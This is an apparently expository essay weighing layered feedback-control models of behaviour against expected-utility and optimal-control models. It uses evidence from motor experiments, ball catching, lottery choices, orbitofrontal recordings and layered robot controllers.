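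Even if the errors added perfectly, that wouldn't show that there are two layers. If a single controller responds to every disturbance in proportion to its size, its response to a bump and a bend together is the sum of its responses to each, and its worst-case errors add up in the same way. The addition is therefore evidence that the players' control is roughly linear, which is also consistent with a single optimal controller.

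In a second experiment, the researchers delayed the effect of the steering wheel by up to 0.4 seconds or gave the players up to 0.8 seconds of extra warning. Separately, they rounded the wheel's effect to between 1 and 7 bits. In a final condition they did both, adding 0.05 seconds of delay for each extra bit to imitate a nerve that trades speed for precision. Nakahira and colleagues use the earlier formula for delay and rounding with a = 1. The rounding error then falls from 1 with one bit to 1/7 with three and 1/31 with five, while each extra step of delay adds the same amount of error. The players' error with both delay and rounding was roughly the sum of their errors with each alone, minus their error with neither.

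This is a better test of the theory because the experimenters set the delay and the number of bits instead of inferring them from the behaviour. But the theory describes how well any controller can do, so a good match doesn't show what kind of controller the players have.

Eye movements provide clearer evidence of separate pathways. If a person keeps their head still and waves a hand from side to side, the hand starts to blur at one or two cycles per second. If they hold the hand still and shake their head instead, it starts to blur only above about 20 cycles per second. The image moves across the eye in both cases, but different mechanisms compensate for the movement. When the head turns, the vestibulo-ocular reflex uses signals from the inner ear to turn the eyes the other way, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. Following a moving hand depends on vision, which has a delay of about 100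 milliseconds.

The theory predicts that a reflex that gets no warning does best with a few thick, fast fibres, while a visual system that can look ahead does best with many thin ones. The nerves differ in this way. The vestibular nerve, which comes from the inner ear, has about 20,000 fibres with an average diameter of 3 micrometres. The optic nerve has about a million, with an average diameter of 0.6 micrometres. The optic nerve has about 50 times as many fibres, but they take up only about twice the space because a fibre's cross-sectional area depends on the square of its diameter.

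The optic nerve may need more fibres simply because an image contains more information than the speed of the head in three dimensions, but that would not explain why the vestibular fibres are so thick. Nakahira and colleagues point out that many thin fibres would be the better design if nerves had evolved only to carry as much information as possible for the energy they use. The thick fibres make sense if speed matters for control.

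The reflex is a poor example of Powers's kind of layering, though. It turns the eyes without sensing whether the image has stayed still, so it is not a feedback loop. The visual system and the cerebellum detect any slip of the image and slowly adjust the strength of the reflex, for instance when somebody gets new glasses. This slower loop sets the reflex's gain rather than its reference.

### Correcting only what matters

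In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), Todorov and Jordan started from the purpose of a movement. Their controller continually senses the body's state and responds to minimise the expected cost, which combines task failure and effort.

Suppose two fingers have to press on a scale with a total force of 20, and the total is too high by e. If u₁ and u₂ are the changes in the two forces, and r is the weight on effort, the cost is

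(e + u₁ + u₂)² + r(u₁² + u₂²)

and the best response is to change each force by −e/(2 + r). If the total is 2 too high and r is 0.5, each finger eases off by 0.8. The difference between the two fingers has no effect on the answer. A split of 12 and 8 meets the target as well as one of 10 and 10, so the controller leaves it alone. Evening out the forces would take effort and would also add errors, because muscles are noisier when they work harder. Over many attempts the total will therefore vary little while the split varies a lot. Todorov and Jordan called this the minimal intervention principle.

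When Todorov and Jordan asked people to move a hand through a series of widely spaced targets, the paths varied more between the targets than at them. Adding targets along the way reduced the variation between the original ones. Planning one ideal path and holding the hand to it would not explain why the paths varied so much less near the targets.

This is strong evidence against fixed paths, but not against Powers's view that people control the variable the task is about. A loop that senses the total force and drives both fingers with a gain of 0.4 would follow the same rule as the optimal controller in the example. Marken's participants had likewise held the gaps steady while the cursors moved.

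Optimal control adds a way to predict that variable in advance. If the task changes from pressing with a total force of 20 to pressing equally hard with both fingers, the cost function changes, so the controller should start to correct the difference between the two forces and ignore the total. Powers's test can detect such a change, but his theory doesn't say which variable a new task will lead people to control or how strongly. But the optimal control prediction depends on the assumed cost function, and a theorist who adjusts r after seeing the data can explain almost any strength of correction.

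Friston's *What is optimal about motor control?* (2011) narrows the philosophical gap between the two sides and argues that the brain doesn't need cost functions for movement. In his active inference account, the brain predicts the signals that sensors in the limb would send if the desired movement were under way, and reflexes move the limb until the signals match the predictions. These predictions work much as references do in Powers's hierarchy. Friston can also write the goals as prior beliefs that play the same role as a cost function, so an experimenter who measured only the movement would struggle to tell the three theories apart.

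Fitts' law describes the trade-off between speed and accuracy in reaching. Doubling the distance to a target, or halving its width, adds about the same amount of time to the reach. *Fitts' Law for speed-accuracy trade-off describes a diversity-enabled sweet spot* (2019) explains the law by the body's mixture of fast components and accurate ones. This is an argument for varied hardware, which an optimal controller could exploit as well as a stack of feedback loops could, so it also doesn't favour either model.

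### Running to catch a ball

Catching a ball seems to call for prediction, because the catcher has to reach the landing place by the time the ball does. But there is a simple feedback rule that does the job. Ignoring air resistance, a ball that stays in the air for T seconds has a height of g·t(T − t)/2 after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If its horizontal speed is v, its distance from the landing place is v(T − t). For a fielder already standing there, the tangent of the angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance:

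tan α = g·t / (2v)

For a fielder standing where a ball will land, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation rises at a constant rate. If the ball will land in front of the fielder, the rise slows down, and if it will land behind them, the rise speeds up. The fielder can run forwards when the rise slows and backwards when it speeds up. A fielder who keeps the rise steady will meet the ball without working out where it will land.

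McLeod and Dienes tested this in *Do fielders know where to go to catch the ball or only how to get there?* (1996) and found that fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of tan α close to zero, instead of hurrying to the landing place and waiting there. Parker describes a related model by Marken in which one loop holds the ball's sideways visual angle constant and another holds constant its vertical speed in the field of view. The model produces realistic running paths, and later studies found that it also fitted people chasing objects that move unpredictably, with no standard trajectory from which to calculate a landing place.

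For ordinary throws, a fielder who calculated the landing place could run much the same path as one who followed the visual rule. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (2009), Fink, Foo and Warren therefore changed the simulated ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. A fielder who had predicted the landing place from the early part of the flight should keep heading there, while one following the visual rule should respond to the change. The players' movements fit the visual rule. They did not fit prediction from a model of the trajectory, or another visual rule in which fielders keep the ball's image moving along a straight line.

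This experiment refutes planners that predict once and then run. It doesn't refute optimal control, because an optimal controller that keeps watching will also respond when the ball does something unexpected. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) treated catching as a decision problem with partial observation, gave the catcher noisy vision and a reaction time, and calculated the best policies. If the catcher had enough time to keep watching the ball, these policies reproduced the known visual rules, including the one for tan α. When the flight was short compared with the catcher's reaction time, the best policy was to predict where the ball would go and run there. The balance between noise in vision and noise in the ball's motion also affected which policy was best.

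The derivation explains why the visual rule is a good one, but it doesn't show that fielders calculate the rule, which they could have learned by practice. The derivation also gives a new way to compare the models. If the flight was short or vision was delayed, a fielder who knew only the visual rule would keep using it and miss more balls, whereas one who behaved like the optimal controller would switch to prediction at roughly the calculated point where watching is no longer good enough.

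### Changing the payoffs and the muscles

A single feedback law can describe how a person moves and also be the best policy for some cost function, as in Kalman's inverse problem. A good fit by one model therefore needn't count against the other. To tell the models apart, an experimenter has to change something that alters the best policy, such as the payoff for errors or the strength of a muscle, and see whether the person's feedback law changes to match.

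In a 2003 pointing experiment, Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy varied the payoffs for touching discs on a screen. People had 700 milliseconds to touch a green disc, which earned points, while an overlapping red disc lost them points. Such quick movements scatter around the point of aim, so aiming at the middle of the green disc risked hitting the red one. People aimed further from the red disc when the penalty was larger, and their scores were close to the highest expected for their degree of scatter. A feedback loop with its reference fixed at the centre of the target would not have moved its aim. A layered system could do so if an upper level moved the reference, but that level would have to weigh gains and losses by their probability in some way, which is what expected-utility theory describes.

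In *Muscle coordination is habitual rather than optimal* (2012), de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll recorded the electrical activity of people's wrist muscles and used it to move a cursor on a computer. They then reprogrammed the computer as though one muscle had been paralysed. People responded by using all their muscles harder in the usual pattern, including the one that no longer moved the cursor, whereas an efficient controller would have relied on the muscles that still worked. People also kept using a muscle when the computer made its force very noisy.

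In *Optimal isn't good enough* (2012), Loeb argues that the body has so many muscles and spinal circuits that searching for the best possible pattern of muscle activity would take far too long. People instead learn by trial and error until they find a pattern that works well enough, and then keep it as a habit. Different people may settle on different habits, which an optimal control model with one cost function for everyone would miss.

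Longer practice with the altered muscles might have changed the patterns. But in the short term, people adjust where they aim in a way that nearly maximises expected utility, without changing how they coordinate their muscles. A layered controller with a flexible top level and rigid lower levels would behave like this, provided that the top level took account of payoffs and probabilities. A single optimiser that controlled everything from the choice of aim to the activity of each muscle would do so only if its cost function included a large penalty for changing habits.

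## How each model explains choice, and what choice experiments show

In a tracking experiment, the researcher tells people what to aim at. Animals and people usually have to choose their own goals, and economists developed the expected-utility model to describe how they choose. The layered control model has to explain the same choices with references, errors and gains, which it does fairly well when the options are movements but much less well when they are gambles.

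### Competing actions

A control hierarchy can make some choices without comparing options. When a person at a desk gets cold, a loop that controls warmth can change the reference of a lower loop from "at the desk" to "by the radiator", and still lower loops move the body there. Choosing becomes difficult when fetching a jumper would also work, because the person can't go to the radiator and the wardrobe at once.

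Pezzulo and Cisek (2016), in *Navigating the Affordance Landscape*, treat such cases as a competition between actions. An animal's surroundings offer opportunities for action, or affordances, and its brain prepares several actions in parallel until one wins. Predicted payoffs bias the competition, as do predictions about which new affordances an action will create. A cold person may open the wardrobe, for example, because doing so makes the jumper available. Cisek's *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* keeps feedback control as the foundation, since each action serves to reduce a deviation from some desirable state. It extends the idea to social life, where an animal that can predict how others will react to its actions can use those actions to control them.

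Cisek and Pastor-Bernier (2014), in *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions*, give the example of a mouse running towards an obstacle. While the obstacle is far off, the paths to its left and right point in nearly the same direction, and the mouse can run straight ahead, which is roughly their average. Close up, the average leads into the obstacle, so the mouse has to pick a side. In their account, areas of the cortex map possible movements, and each candidate movement is a peak of activity on the map. The peaks suppress one another, more strongly the more the movements differ, while other brain regions add biases that reflect rewards, drawbacks and learned rules. The animal has decided when one peak is strong enough to suppress the rest, without a central executive ranking the options.

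Pastor-Bernier and Cisek recorded cells in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to prepare arm movements, while monkeys moved a cursor to targets with different rewards. When there was only one target, the size of its reward did not affect how much the cells fired. When there were two, a cell fired more if the reward for its preferred target was larger than the other, and less if it was smaller. The other target's reward had a much stronger effect when the targets were 120 or 180 degrees apart than when they were 60 degrees apart. The monkeys also reacted slightly faster when the targets were closer together, taking 265 milliseconds on average at 60 degrees and 273 at 120.

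Cisek and Pastor-Bernier argue that no economic theory predicts the effect of distance, because three drops of juice are better than two by the same amount wherever the targets are. The effect is good evidence that part of the competition takes place in a map of movements, but weaker evidence against maximising. Someone in a hurry can gain by setting off between two nearby targets and deciding on the way, because the correction is small, but gains nothing by setting off between targets on opposite sides. So an optimal controller might also be sensitive to distance, although Cisek and Pastor-Bernier would call that explanation post hoc. Their own model requires inputs that carry the absolute value of each option, and it doesn't explain how the brain arrives at those values.

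*Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* (2025) reports a similar competition in people. When participants had to choose between two targets, they took longer to start reaching than with one target, but were better at stopping on a signal. The paper proposes that competing actions weaken each other, which makes the winner easier to cancel. But a slower start also leaves more time for the stop signal to take effect, so better stopping would be likely even if the actions didn't weaken each other.

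Another experiment that Cisek and Pastor-Bernier describe shows how the two models can fit together. Fifteen tokens jump one at a time, every 200 milliseconds, to one of two targets, and the subject guesses which target will get most of them. After a guess the remaining tokens move faster, so guessing early saves time. People and monkeys both settled for weaker evidence the longer they had waited. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier attribute this to an urgency signal that rises during each trial and makes the competition easier to win. They expect such a signal because accepting weaker evidence over time earns the most reward per minute, so they use maximisation to argue how the brain should tune the competition.

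### Drives as competing governors

Slime Mold Time Mold, a pseudonymous group of bloggers, apply the same idea to motivation in *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025). They describe the mind as a collection of "governors", which are feedback loops for hunger, temperature, danger and so on. Each governor's error is a feeling, and the governor votes for actions that would reduce that error. Stronger governors get more votes, and the group attributes differences in personality to differences in governors' strength.

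Unresolved conflict between governors produces hesitation. *A new paradigm for psychology research* (2025), an interview on Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, describes sparrows in a park when somebody scatters crumbs too close to their own feet. The birds approach, stop short, and then edge forward more and more slowly. Suppose that at x metres from the person, hunger pushes a sparrow forward with a strength of 4 − 0.5x and fear pushes it back with a strength of 8 − 2x. The two balance at about 2.7 metres. If the bird is hungrier and hunger pushes with a strength of 6 − 0.5x, they balance at about 1.3 metres.

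A sparrow that stops at 2.7 metres has no food and isn't safe either. An expected-utility maximiser might still stop there, because waiting may reveal whether the person is dangerous, and a maximiser will put off food or safety for useful information. The accounts differ once the bird has nothing left to learn. A maximiser would then eat or leave, whereas two balanced drives could hold the bird in place indefinitely.

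The bird's choice can depend on how the votes combine. Suppose hunger gives 5 votes to the crumbs, while fear gives 4 to the hedge and cold gives 3 to the hedge. If the votes add up, the hedge wins by 7 to 5, and the bird is maximising a weighted sum whose weights change with its errors. If the drive with the largest error alone decides, the bird goes for the crumbs. An experimenter could learn more from cases like this, where two weaker drives favour the same option against a stronger one, than from a contest between two drives.

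Slime Mold Time Mold argue that building a mind around "value" leads to contradictions, because a glass of water is valuable in a desert and nearly worthless beside a lake. This argument works against a theory that gives every object a fixed value, but not against expected-utility theory, which assigns utilities to outcomes, and drinking when thirsty is a different outcome from drinking when not. The governors also explain why the water's value changes, which the utility function only records.

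It is hard to say what would refute the picture as a whole. When asked what it implies about fear, Slime Mold Time Mold answered that behaviour should change beyond some level of perceived danger, that this level should differ between people and might shift with circumstances, and that fear should compete with other motives. Many theories of fear would predict most of this. When people seek out danger, Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that a separate governor may keep danger from falling too low, or that a status governor may be pushing them towards the risk. With perhaps hundreds of governors to choose from, a theorist could easily find one to explain any behaviour. A later instalment opens with a quotation claiming that a clever enough investigator can always discover what a subject is controlling. This makes the picture harder to refute, because a theorist can blame any failure on the investigator.

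Particular governors are easier to test. Slime Mold Time Mold propose giving an animal that lacks vitamin C a choice between plain water and water with the vitamin added. If it showed no preference, that would count against a governor for vitamin C. They also concede that anger is one of the worst fits for their model. Greenberg argued that anger is a response to somebody who threatens what one values, and that angry behaviour often provokes the other person and makes both angrier. Slime Mold Time Mold replied that anger eventually falls to zero, but this doesn't show that negative feedback is responsible, since a fire also dies out when it runs out of fuel. Negative feedback requires the behaviour to reduce the error that produced it. If angry people reliably act in ways that increase the provocation, anger is not an error signal of this kind.

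### Gambles

Suppose a doctor can give a ward one dose of either drug A or drug B. Drug A has a 50% chance of saving ten patients and, independently, a 20% chance of killing one. Drug B has an 80% chance of saving five and never kills anyone. If every life counts equally, A's expected value is 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 lives and B's is 4, so an expected-utility maximiser gives A. A feedback loop that senses how many patients are alive can't use that number to choose between the drugs, because neither drug changes it until it is too late to switch.

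One writer sympathetic to Powers's theory, asked how a controller would deal with such a case, conceded that it would also have to represent probabilities and look ahead. He sketched a design in which the controlled variable is a distribution of possible outcomes. A simulator predicts the distribution that each plan would produce, and the controller keeps its current plan until it finds a better one. But the controller needs a function to rank the distributions, and he admitted that this would be the same thing as the utility function.

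He may have conceded slightly too much. Any consistent ranking of distributions needs some scale, but the scale needn't be an average. A controller could rank the drugs by the chance that somebody dies, and so choose B, or by how far the predicted distribution is from a preferred one. The active inference agent that chose the faulty heater over a guaranteed 18 degrees did something like the second. A controller that can handle gambles must therefore compare whole prospects, which makes it much more like a maximiser, but it can still violate the independence axiom.

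The design would also have some observable effects on behaviour. When no plan is clearly better than the rest, the controller sticks with the first it found, much as people often demand more for something they own than they would pay for it. It can start on a mediocre plan and switch when it finds a better one, without a separate stage of deliberation. And if its effort depends only on the size of the error, it may try even when trying is useless. Suppose a person is about to fall into a hole and a robot can't reach them in time. A robot built as a maximiser would save its battery if it knew this, while one built as a simple controller would run anyway. Many people feel that the robot ought to run, but they may only be allowing for the chance that it is wrong about the distance, which would make running worthwhile for a maximiser too.

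### A utility function or a process

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Sotala (2010) accepts that one could in principle build an enormously complicated utility function for any person, but argues that it would be a misleading model. He quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who objected that utility theories don't explain where utilities come from, why they change, or what happens while someone is deciding.

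Sotala describes decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993, as an alternative. It starts from expected utility and adds complications one at a time. In his example, option A pays 200 if event 1 happens and −200 if event 2 happens, while B pays −500 and 500. If event 1 has a probability of 60%, A's expected value is 40 and B's is −100, so a maximiser always takes A. In decision field theory, a person attends to one event at a time. Thinking about event 1 favours A by 700, and thinking about event 2 favours B by the same amount. The person keeps sampling events until one option is far enough ahead.

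Suppose each thought has a 60% chance of being about event 1, which favours A. Someone who decides after a single thought picks A 60% of the time. Someone who waits until one option is two thoughts ahead picks A 69% of the time, after about 4 thoughts on average. Someone who waits for a lead of five picks A 88% of the time, after about 19 thoughts. Past experience can also give one option a head start. If B starts one thought ahead, a person who needs a lead of two will usually choose B, but one who needs a lead of five will choose A 82% of the time. Unlike a plain utility function, the theory therefore predicts both how long people will take to decide and that they will favour the familiar option when rushed and the better one when they have longer.

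This model describes the mechanism of choice better than expected utility does, but it isn't a feedback loop of Powers's kind. It has no reference value, and it doesn't act on the world and sense the result until the decision is over. The payoffs are still utilities, and Sotala notes that the 1993 version assumes they stay constant over time, which he thinks is false of people.

The replies to his essay defended utility functions on practical grounds. One commenter argued that microeconomics predicts behaviour well from very simple assumptions, such as that people buy less of something when its price rises, and that decision field theory's success in artificial laboratory tasks may not justify its complexity. Sotala agreed that utility functions can be useful in such cases. But the price example is weaker evidence for utility functions than it seems, because Gary Becker showed in 1962 that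 even shoppers who choose at random will, on average, buy less of something when its price rises, simply because their budgets are limited. If shoppers have £60 each and divide it at random between apples and bread, they spend an average of £30 on apples, which buys 30 apples at £1 each but only 15 at £2.

Another reader wondered why nobody gets rich from money pumps if people don't have utility functions, and suggested that people avoid bets that look clever. A third combined Powers's theory with the psychiatrist George Ainslie's work on how people discount the future. In this proposal, the gap between a sensed variable and its reference motivates action, and a discounted prediction of the consequences determines which action is taken. This supporter of Powers, like the writer who was asked about gambles, concluded that the control loops needed a forecast.

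### Choices between lotteries

Economists have mostly tested expected utility by asking people to choose between lotteries. The best-known test comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. In dollars, it involves four options:

| Option | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

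People choose between A and B and then between C and D. Many prefer A, since it is certain, and D, since 10% and 11% seem nearly the same. No utility function allows both choices. Set the utility of nothing at 0, and write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B then means that

u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1), so 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5)

whereas choosing D over C means that 0.10·u(5) > 0.11·u(1). Being more cautious about money changes u(5) relative to u(1), but it can't make both inequalities true.

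Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a version with smaller sums in 1979. They asked 72 people to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Only 18% took the gamble. When the 66% chance of 2,400 was removed from both options, leaving a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, 83% took the riskier one. Random mistakes can't explain this if they make up fewer than half of each person's answers, because the majority should then favour the same side both times.

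In 2020 Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the choices from Kahneman and Tversky's paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the results held up, though some effects were smaller. But Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed the experiments on Allais's pattern and called it fragile. It is likely to appear when the sums are large and hypothetical, and some designs reverse it. Expected utility rules out both the pattern and its reverse, so it fails as an exact description of people's choices in either case.

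A controller doesn't necessarily explain these choices better. One that chooses the option most likely to reach a reference sum of $1 million picks A (100% against 99%) and then C (11% against 10%). With a reference of $5 million, it picks B and D. To produce the usual pattern of A and D, its reference would have to be $1 million in the first choice and $5 million in the second. People may aim for a larger sum when neither option is certain, but a theorist would need an independent reason to say so.

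Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, but it explains Allais's pattern by the way it weights probabilities. Going from 99% to 100% counts for more than going from 10% to 11%. The reference point is also only a baseline for judging outcomes, and the theory includes no mechanism for keeping the person there.

Preference reversals are harder to explain for any theory with one stable scale of value, because the bet a person prefers should also be worth more money to them. In an example from Cisek and Pastor-Bernier, a person chooses between a 90% chance of $8 and a 50% chance of $16. People tend to choose the safer bet, but when they price each bet separately, they tend to price the riskier one higher. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found this pattern in 1971 with pairs of similar bets. Of their 173 participants, 127 gave the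 riskier bet a higher price every time they had chosen the safer one.

To explain preference reversals, psychologists have proposed that people overprice long shots, that they misjudge probabilities, or that they use a different rule for choosing than for pricing. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier relate the reversals to the way animals find food in the wild, usually one item at a time. A small fruit in the dry season may be more rewarding than a large one in a time of plenty. An animal that remembers how rewarding each kind was may later pick the small fruit when it sees both together. Alex Kacelnik and his colleagues have found mistakes of this sort in experiments. The animal seems to use a stored value that no longer applies. Neither model in its simple form predicts this, because a maximiser that knew its present needs would take the large fruit, and so would a control loop that responded to its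 present hunger.

### The same lotteries as movements

In the pointing experiment by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, people earned close to the highest possible expected score. Such scores are good evidence of near-optimal aiming only when the penalty is large, as it was in some conditions, where it was five times the reward. A simplified version in which only errors to the left or right matter shows why. A green strip is 18 mm wide and worth 100 points, a red strip covers its left-hand 4.5 mm and extends well past its left edge, and a person's touches scatter around their aim with a standard deviation of 4 mm. If the penalty for touching red is 100 points, the best aim is about 2 mm to the right of the green strip's centre and earns 91 points on average. Aiming at the centre, which ignores the penalty, still earns 85, or 93% of the best score. If the penalty is 500 points, the best aim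 earns 81 and the centre only 32.

People handle risk well when touching targets but seem to handle it badly on paper. The experiments differ in many other ways, so Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009) gave the same people the same lotteries in both forms. Participants first practised touching targets at speed so that the researchers could measure how much their touches scattered, then size a target to give a particular person a particular probability of hitting it. In the motor form, people chose which target they would rather try to hit, and in the verbal form they read the probabilities and payoffs.

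People took more risks in the motor form. When Wu and colleagues fitted prospect theory to each person's choices, they found no systematic difference in how people valued the money. But people gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little in written lotteries, and did the opposite in motor lotteries. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone treats a 90% chance as 80% in writing and as 95% when pointing. Offered a certain £85 or a 90% chance of £100, they will take the £85 on paper but try for the target in the motor form. Expected utility fails in both forms, so it would be wrong to conclude that only the motor system maximises it. The same person can aim almost optimally and still make distorted choices between targets.

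Motor and verbal choices may differ partly because people learn the odds differently. Hertwig and colleagues (2004) told some people the probabilities of two options and let others sample the options by pressing buttons, which required no skilled movement. When the choice was between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points, 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had sampled. In a motor lottery, people also learn the odds from practice, so a gap between motor and verbal choices needn't reflect two systems in the brain.

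Lotteries can therefore show whether people's choices fit a single utility function when the options, payoffs and probabilities are given, and often the choices don't fit. The expected-utility formula needs these inputs, so lotteries are a convenient way to test it. They are a poor test of a feedback loop because the chooser acts once and has nothing to correct, so a loop's failure to predict Allais's pattern is little evidence about whether loops control the rest of what the person does. Tracking tasks favour feedback models in the same way, because the experimenter supplies the variable and the target, and the participant never has to decide what is worth pursuing. The pointing and token tasks are fairer, because in both people have to weigh payoffs against probabilities that depend on what they do or when they do it.

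### Whether the brain computes one value

Choices alone can't show whether the brain calculates utilities, so neuroscientists have looked for them in brain activity. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, a drop of A is worth three of B to it. Some cells fired in proportion to this value for one of the juices on offer, and others in proportion to the value of the juice the monkey chose. Their firing did not depend on which side the juice was on or which way the monkey had to look.

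Such cells fit the theory that the brain values every option on a single scale, but their firing might instead reflect attention or excitement, which also increase with a better juice. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) that the brain doesn't compute values on a single scale by default. They pointed out that economists infer value from choices, which limits what a correlation with value can reveal, and that people often choose by rules of thumb that need no such scale. An animal could also learn directly which action to take in each situation. After many trials it would usually take the better juice, and an observer could describe its choices with values that its brain never calculated.

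The best evidence that cells in the orbitofrontal cortex influence choice, and don't just accompany it, comes from interventions. In 2020 Ballesta, Shi, Conen and Padoa-Schioppa stimulated this area electrically in monkeys. A weak current during an offer shifted choices as though that offer had become more valuable, and a strong current made choices more erratic. The result doesn't settle what the cells encode, because raising the tendency to take the offered juice would have much the same effect as raising its value.

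Results in rodents are mixed. Gardner and colleagues (2017) switched off the lateral orbitofrontal cortex in rats and found that this did not affect well-practised choices between foods. In mice, Kuwabara and colleagues (2020) found that switching off a corresponding area disrupted choices between juices. A second study by Gardner and colleagues (2020) may explain some of the conflict. Rats needed the region when they first chose between familiar foods they had never seen paired, but no longer needed it after they had established a preference. This is consistent with the brain working out the value of unfamiliar options and then relying on habit, roughly as people do when coordinating their wrist muscles.

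Gore and colleagues (2023) found that rats needed this region for economic choices, but that its activity mostly reflected spatial aspects of the decision, such as the direction of the choice. That is closer to Cisek's competing movements than to a common scale of value. The monkeys' cells seem closer to a common scale, but the monkeys only compared drinks. Juices satisfy much the same drive, so a single scale for them is compatible with separate governors for thirst, warmth and danger. A stricter test would make a thirsty, cold animal choose between juice and heat, and check whether the same cells track the value of both.

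## Evidence from robots and language models

Anyone with a robot's program can read the rules it follows, which isn't possible with a fielder catching a ball. Robots also show which designs work when computing power is limited and conditions change while the robot is computing. Language models are harder to interpret, because researchers can inspect every number in an open model without learning its preferences. To test whether the expected-utility model fits them, researchers have therefore mostly asked language models to choose between options, as economists do with people.

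### From one cycle to layers

Early mobile robots worked in a single cycle of sensing their surroundings, building a description of them, planning what to do and then doing it. In *Hierarchical Control*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook on artint.info, David Poole and Alan Mackworth call this a bad architecture because quick reactions have to wait for slow reasoning. A robot moving at one metre per second with a two-second cycle travels two metres before it can respond to a chair. Poole and Mackworth also doubt that any single description of the world would suit every use.

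They recommend a stack of controllers, each of which treats the layers below it as a body that takes commands and reports back. Their example is a delivery robot that moves at a constant speed, can't stop, and has a single touch sensor, a whisker pointing ahead and to the right. The top layer keeps a list of places to visit and passes down the coordinates of the next one as a target. The middle layer steers towards the target and turns left whenever the whisker touches something. The bottom layer turns the wheels and reports the robot's position. No layer has a map of the obstacles, but in simulation the robot gets round them and reaches every place on its list.

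The robot's program contains a reference, the target position, but no probabilities or utilities. An observer could still fit a utility function to the robot, as to anything else. The middle layer gives up on a target after 200 steps, and the top layer then moves on to the next place whether or not the robot arrived. Because it has no scale of value, the robot cannot weigh a missed delivery against the time another attempt would take. The designer could add a rule to try twice, but choosing a good rule would require knowing how much each delivery matters.

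In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed controlling robots with layers that had no central plan or shared model of the world. His lowest layer moved the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensors to motors, and a higher layer could override particular signals in a lower one. Brooks called this arrangement subsumption. If a higher layer failed, the lower ones still kept the robot from hitting things. Robots built this way moved through ordinary offices in real time. One, Herbert, looked for drinks cans and picked them up, and another, Genghis, walked over rough ground on six legs.

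The overrides also made these robots hard to extend. Erann Gat argued in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) that subsumption had reached a plateau, largely because the layers weren't modular. The designer of a higher layer had to know the internal workings of the lower one, and a small change to the lower layer could force a redesign of the higher one. Passing down a target avoids much of this trouble. An engineer could replace the delivery robot's whisker with a camera without changing the top layer. Many designers therefore put a planner back on top of the fast reactions, with a layer in between to sequence those reactions. Matni and colleagues later derived three similar layers from one global problem. Brooks had shown that a robot can cope with a changing office without calculating the value of anything, but his approach did less well on tasks with many interdependent steps.

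### Stepping stones

The designer of a robot with a slow layer and a fast one has to decide which layer should enforce a safety rule. Grandia, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Layered Safety for Legged Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tested this choice on ANYmal, a four-legged robot that had to trot across irregularly placed stones. The slow layer uses a simplified model of the robot to plan the motion of the body and legs a short way ahead. The fast layer uses the full physics to turn the plan into forces at the joints.

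The safety rule concerns a foot in the air, which has to stay inside a region that shrinks onto the chosen stone by the time the foot lands. In its "barrier" form, the rule also limits how fast the foot may approach the edge of the region, in proportion to the distance left. (Matni and colleagues' robot kept clear of the wall in the same way.) In its plainer form, the rule applies only to where the foot is. Grandia and colleagues compared five combinations in simulation:

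| Rule in the slow layer | Rule in the fast layer | Steps | Missteps | Seconds outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | barrier | 28 | 5 | 2.4 |
| barrier | none | 140 | 6 | 2.3 |
| plain | none | 140 | 5 | 15.3 |
| plain | barrier | 140 | 0 | 2.6 |
| barrier | barrier | 140 | 0 | 0.4 |

With the rule only in the fast layer, the robot lost stability after 28 steps. The planner kept choosing footholds without regard to the stones, so the fast layer had to make abrupt last-moment corrections. With the rule only in the slow layer, the robot crossed all the stones but sometimes landed slightly off, by 2.5 mm on average with the barrier form and 4.3 mm with the plain form. With the rule in both layers, it made no missteps in 140 steps, which is still compatible with a true misstep rate of about 2%. Grandia and colleagues also ran the barrier version on a physical ANYmal, planning 30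 times a second and correcting 400 times a second. The robot rarely broke the constraints, but the paper gives no count of missteps for that trial.

All five controllers had two layers, so the experiment doesn't compare a layered robot with an unlayered one. It shows that a planner must account for the limits of the layer below to be safe, and that good reflexes don't make up for a plan that ignores the terrain. Both layers also optimise. The slow layer minimises an objective function over the next stretch of movement, and the fast layer finds the permitted forces that come closest to producing the planned acceleration. Supporters of either model of agency could reasonably cite this robot as an example.

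### Slow planners and fast motor networks

Engineers designed ANYmal's layers by hand, whereas newer robots learn theirs from data using vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The part that processes images and language is usually large and slow. *Helix*, a February 2025 announcement from the humanoid robot company Figure, describes a vision-language network with 7 billion parameters that updates 7 to 9 times a second. This network passes a list of numbers summarising the task to a motor network with 80 million parameters, which issues commands 200 times a second. The motor network also receives the latest images and joint positions directly, so it can adjust a grasp about 25 times before the next summary arrives.

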